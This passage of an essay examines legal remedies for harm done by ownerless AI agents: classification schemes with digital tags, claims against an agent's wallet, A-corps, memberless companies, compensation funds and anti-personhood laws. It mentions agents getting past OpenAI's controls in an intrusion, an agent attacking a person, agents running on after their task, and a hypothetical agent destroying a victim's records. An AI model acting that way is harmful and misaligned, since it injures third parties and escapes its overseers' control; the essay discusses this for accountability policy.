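They also discuss reviving outlawry, by which medieval courts withdrew the law's protection from a wrongdoer. Other agents would refuse to deal with an outlawed agent, and anyone could seize its assets without being liable. Allowing private seizure seems unwise because investigators often group blockchain addresses wrongly. A mistake could cost an innocent person his savings and leave him with nobody to sue.

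### Pomeranians, pit bulls, foxes and wolves

It would be better to keep such an agent away from Nadia's records in the first place. That is a main aim of a scheme from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center by Jordi Weinstock, Jonathan Zittrain and Josh Joseph. They sort agents by how dangerous they are and how "domesticated" they are, meaning whether somebody controls and answers for them. The examples below come from Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), an interview with Weinstock.

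| | Somebody answers for it | Nobody answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Less dangerous | Pomeranian: Air Canada's chatbot | Fox: the agent that attacked Shambaugh |
| More dangerous | Pit bull: a military AI system | Wolf: an agent that empties a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet |

According to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, owners would remain liable for agents classed as Pomeranians or pit bulls, and pit bulls would face closer regulation. Society would largely tolerate foxes. The government would keep wolves away from anything dangerous, partly with digital "dog tags" that state an agent's owner and permissions. A bank's website could turn away an agent without a tag, and a shop could let it browse but not buy.

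The scheme lets websites act before any harm occurs, when nobody yet knows whether a particular agent is malicious. It also covers agents that no one meant to abandon. Zittrain describes some agents as "set it and forget it" because they keep running after their original task has ended. Weinstock compares them to stray dogs, and also imagines thousands of layers of agents giving each other work, until nobody can trace a harmful act to the person who started it.

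But "domesticated" implies both that an agent is under control and that it has a known owner, and an agent can meet one condition without the other. Harvard Magazine treats the Hugging Face intrusion as a version of the wolf scenario, and the agents had got past OpenAI's controls. Yet OpenAI admitted the agents were its own and can afford to pay for the damage, so for a victim who wants compensation they were pit bulls. Weinstock calls the agent that attacked Shambaugh a fox, on the grounds that it was no longer controllable and had no owner. But it did have an operator who could have switched it off at any time, although Shambaugh couldn't identify that person.

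An agent's class can also change quickly, so its tag might be out of date within a day. Weinstock considers access to money a major source of danger, and strangers can send money to any agent with a wallet, as Truth Terminal's admirers did.

Nadia's agent broke in without showing anyone a tag. The scheme might have stopped it earlier if hosting companies had refused to rent servers to untagged agents. For losses like hers, Weinstock suggests holding the agent itself liable, much as the law treats a company, or using insurance pools and compensation funds.

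### Suing the agent, as if it were a ship

Maritime law already allows some claims against a ship itself, because a ship can do enormous damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. The court arrests the ship. If nobody comes forward to defend it and pay, the court sells it and gives the claimant a share of the proceeds. Leibo and colleagues would treat an ownerless agent the same way, letting a court seize its money and "arrest" its software.

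They argue more broadly that personhood is a bundle of rights and duties, which a society can separate and assign as it finds useful. A company can own property but can't vote. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, which gave legal form to the local Māori people's relationship with it. Nobody had to show that the river was conscious. An agent could likewise have a duty to pay for damage, and an address where claimants can reach it, without any right to welfare or freedom.

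Leibo and colleagues consider a simpler rule, that every agent must have a human or corporate sponsor, but reject it as insufficient because sponsors can die or hide, again leaving the victim with nobody to sue. Hidden sponsors are the main difficulty. Dead sponsors are a smaller problem than Leibo and colleagues suggest, because a dead person's accounts and wallets ordinarily pass to his estate, which the victim can claim against.

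American prosecutors can confiscate the proceeds of crime by bringing a case against the property instead of a person. In *United States v. Approximately 69,370 Bitcoin* (2020), the defendant was a quantity of cryptocurrency that the government already controlled. Victims can often apply for a share of forfeited money, so Nadia might recover something from the wallet without a court having to treat it as a person.

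Arresting a ship also tends to make its owner come forward to get it back. Seizing $50,000 might have the same effect on someone who released an agent carelessly and needs the money, but a criminal would probably give it up to stay anonymous. A ship also has to enter a port eventually, whereas an agent's software can be in several countries at once, and arresting one copy doesn't affect the others.

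The greatest weakness of seizing an agent's assets is that it may have very few. Leibo and colleagues suggest requiring agents to have registered capital or insurance, a "digital peculium". In Roman law, the *peculium* was a fund that an owner let a slave use for business, and it limited the owner's liability to the fund's value. A modern version could ensure that there was something to seize, but only from agents that registered.

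### A company for every agent

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose putting AI agents inside a new kind of company called an A-corp. Humans would own it and AI systems would run it. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued.

They designed it to solve two problems of identity. "Thin" identity means connecting each act of an AI to a human. "Thick" identity means telling one AI agent from another, so that a penalty falls on the agent that misbehaved. They illustrate the second problem with twins, Anna and Betty. If everyone blames Anna for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishment won't improve Betty's behaviour. With AI, it is hard even to count the agents. One request to improve a home internet connection might set off 17 copies of one model, which consult several others and disappear within minutes.

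An A-corp avoids the need to count AIs. The company has a secret key, and any act signed with that key is legally the company's, whichever AI signed it. The AI in charge can give others limited permissions, such as to spend up to $100. Anyone dealing with the company can check a signature against a public registry, which also records the human owners. After an accident, investigators would follow the signatures to the company and then to its owners.

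Arbel and colleagues argue that owners alone can't prevent every harm, because the purpose of using an agent is to avoid watching everything it does. They compare holding only owners liable to a legal system in which Walmart, but never the employee, could be liable when an employee attacked somebody. If the A-corp has to pay damages from its own funds, the AI systems running it will have less money for computing power and be less able to pursue their goals. Arbel and colleagues expect the systems to take care to avoid harm for that reason, and to guard the key against other AIs with different aims.

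*AI Agents are not ready*, a paper on the law of agency, argues instead that liability cannot deter AI agents. Arbel and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that an agent doesn't need to feel fear to be deterred, as long as it acts to protect the resources it needs. This is plausible for a capable agent with a long-term goal, but they offer no experiment in which the prospect of a lawsuit made an agent more careful. MJ Rathbun had no known wallet and so nothing obvious to lose. This dispute doesn't affect compensation, since the $50,000 is worth the same to Nadia whether or not losing it changes the agent's behavior.

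The owners would have limited liability. They could lose what they had put into the company, but a court could make them pay the company's debts from their other property only in some cases, such as when they had used the company to hide a fraud or given it too little capital. They would still be liable for their own wrongs, including negligence in creating a harmful system.

The rule about too little capital may be weaker than it sounds. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a taxi hit a pedestrian. The company that owned the taxi had only two taxis and the minimum insurance, and was one of ten such companies in which William Carlton was a shareholder. New York's highest court held that having only the minimum insurance was not enough by itself to make Carlton personally liable. Somebody could similarly divide a risky business among a hundred A-corps. Arbel and colleagues want courts to be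 quick to hold owners liable for splitting businesses this way.

They accept that voluntary registration would not protect strangers, who can't refuse to deal with an unregistered agent as a business can. A pedestrian can't choose which vehicle hits him, and Nadia did not choose to deal with the agent that deleted her records. They would make registration compulsory for agents that take significant actions in public, and require businesses to check for it. A business that didn't check might be jointly liable for the harm. Joint liability would help Nadia most, because the company that rented out the server has an address and probably insurance.

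### Companies that have no members

An A-corp must have human owners, but the law professor Shawn Bayern argues that American law already allows a company without any. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014), he suggested that such a company could give legal form to software that does business on its own account. Somebody sets up a limited liability company, writes an operating agreement that puts software in control, and then leaves the company. According to *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (Bayern, 2019), this lets software make contracts, own property, sue and be sued.

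Fagan was unsure whether the law would force such a company to close, but Bayern thinks regulators would find these structures very hard to prevent, because there are many jurisdictions to choose from and many ways to achieve the same result (*A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations*, Cambridge University Press, 2021).

A memberless company is better for a victim than an anonymous wallet because it has a name and normally an official address where the victim can deliver court papers. If the company keeps money in a bank, a court can order the bank to pay. But once that money is gone, the victim has no owner to pursue.

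LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, considers companies run by algorithms dangerous. He expects them to do best in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over companies that people control. Incorporation would also give an algorithm a legal identity, so it could trade and grow rich without anyone realising that no human was in charge. If one country tightened its rules, the company could move to another.

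Arbel and colleagues, by contrast, think their A-corps would prevent crime. Their answer to LoPucki depends on compulsory disclosure of owners and on controlling things an agent can't easily do without, such as computing power and access to American markets. His warning therefore applies much more strongly to Bayern's companies than to A-corps. It would apply to A-corps too if a country sold registrations without checking who the owners were.

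### Funds for victims

A compensation fund can pay the victim even when there is nobody to sue. Harvard Magazine mentions industry insurance pools and government funds but gives no details. British motor insurance is a useful model. The Motor Insurers' Bureau pays people injured by uninsured drivers and by hit-and-run drivers whom nobody can trace. Motor insurers have to fund the Bureau, so insured drivers bear the cost through their premiums. The Bureau can then try to recover the money from an uninsured driver.

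A fund for victims of AI agents could collect from model providers, hosting companies and registered operators. They all profit from a market in which some agents will do harm anonymously, and each could bear a small payment more easily than one victim could bear the whole loss. Nadia would not have to wait for compensation while investigators traced payments around the world.

Fraud would be a serious problem for a compensation fund. European law lets countries refuse to pay for property damage caused by an unidentified vehicle when nobody was seriously hurt, because a driver who damages his own property can easily blame a stranger. A failing business could also release an anonymous agent to destroy its own records and then claim compensation. Most harm by agents so far has been to data, money or reputation, which is harder to verify than physical injury. The fund would need access to the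 victim's logs and probably a cap on each claim.

### Who pays Nadia

The table applies three of these schemes to Nadia's $200,000 loss. It ignores legal costs and assumes that somebody can access the agent's $50,000. For the A-corp, it also assumes that the agent was registered and that the $50,000 was all the company had.

| Scheme | Who pays | What Nadia receives | Who has a reason to take care next time |
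|---|---|---|---|
| Claim against the agent itself | The agent's wallet | $50,000 | The agent, if losing money affects its behaviour; the releaser, if the money was his |
| A-corp with a careful owner | The company | $50,000 | The owner, who has lost his investment, and perhaps the AI systems in charge |
| A-corp with a careless owner | The company pays $50,000 and the owner $150,000, if he has it | $200,000 | The owner, with all his property at risk |
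| Compensation fund | The fund pays $200,000 and recovers $50,000 from the wallet | $200,000 | Hardly anyone, if all contributors pay the same |

The owner's stake in the A-corp is the same $50,000 that Nadia has just taken, so there is no further $50,000 to collect. The fund's net cost is $150,000, or $1.50 each if 100,000 registered operators share it. If the agent had never registered and the law made the hosting company jointly liable for failing to check, that company might owe the missing $150,000, which would give it a strong reason to check its customers.

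Limited funds also weaken the reason to take care before anything goes wrong. Under Learned Hand's test, skipping a precaution is negligent if its burden, B, is less than the expected loss, P × L. But somebody who can lose only W has a financial reason to take the precaution only if

B < P × min(L, W)

Suppose a $1,000 precaution would remove a 1% chance of a $200,000 loss. The precaution is worth taking because the expected loss is $2,000. But an owner who can lose only $50,000 has an expected loss of $500, so he saves money by skipping the precaution.

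Compulsory insurance for the full $200,000 could correct this. An insurer would have to charge about $2,000, plus its costs, to cover an agent without the precaution, and much less to cover one with it. The owner would save money by taking the precaution, if the insurer could check that he had taken it. A flat contribution to a fund would not give him this incentive, so insurance is the better scheme for registered agents. A fund is still necessary for victims of unregistered agents, and it should be able to recover its money from the agent's wallet and from any company that served the agent without checking that it was registered.

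### Personhood and "responsibility laundering"

Many people fear that if an agent can be sued, the humans behind it will let it take the blame. Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, an essay by a bioethicist, calls this "responsibility laundering". An agent can simulate regret but can't bear a punishment or repair what it has done. The essay proposes instead that every agent have a "human-of-record", a publicly named person who sets the limits of its authority and remains answerable if it exceeds them. That person must always be free to switch the agent off. This is a good rule when people follow it, but it wouldn't help Nadia, whose agent has no human-of-record.

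Some American legislators also worry that people will use AI to avoid responsibility. Cody Maynard, who introduced Oklahoma's bill against AI personhood, told Public Radio Tulsa that AI should have no more rights than a hammer (*Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, 2026). He wanted to stop companies from blaming AI for accidents such as self-driving car crashes. Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored a similar bill in Ohio, told News From The States that courts must find that a human transgressed, "not some machine that somebody hid behind".

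Idaho passed the first such law in 2022, followed by North Dakota and Utah, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Oklahoma's House approved Maynard's bill 94 to 2 in March 2026. The Regulatory Review listed Tennessee's bill as pending in June, while *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* counts it among four that have passed. Both sources consider such laws premature.

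The laws and bills differ in how much they would rule out. Fox News reports that Utah's law forbids courts to recognise AI, land or bodies of water as legal persons, so it would exclude an American equivalent of the Whanganui River. But it probably wouldn't prevent an action against a wallet, because such an action treats the money as property. It might not affect Bayern's memberless company either, because the legal person is the company, not the software. Missouri's bill would also bar AI systems from owning property or holding corporate roles, which would probably make A-corps impossible there.

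Leibo and colleagues can reply that they would assign duties to an agent mainly where nobody can find an owner, so the agent would not be shielding any known person. Arbel and colleagues can reply that every A-corp has an owner who still answers for their own wrongs. The objection is strongest against memberless companies, which somebody could set up so that there is no owner to sue.

Lawmakers could deal with most of the laundering problem by providing that a judgment against an agent never frees the people behind it from liability. If Nadia took the $50,000 and the police identified the person who had carelessly released the agent two years later, she could still sue him for the other $150,000. The time limit for suing him should not run out while he is hiding.
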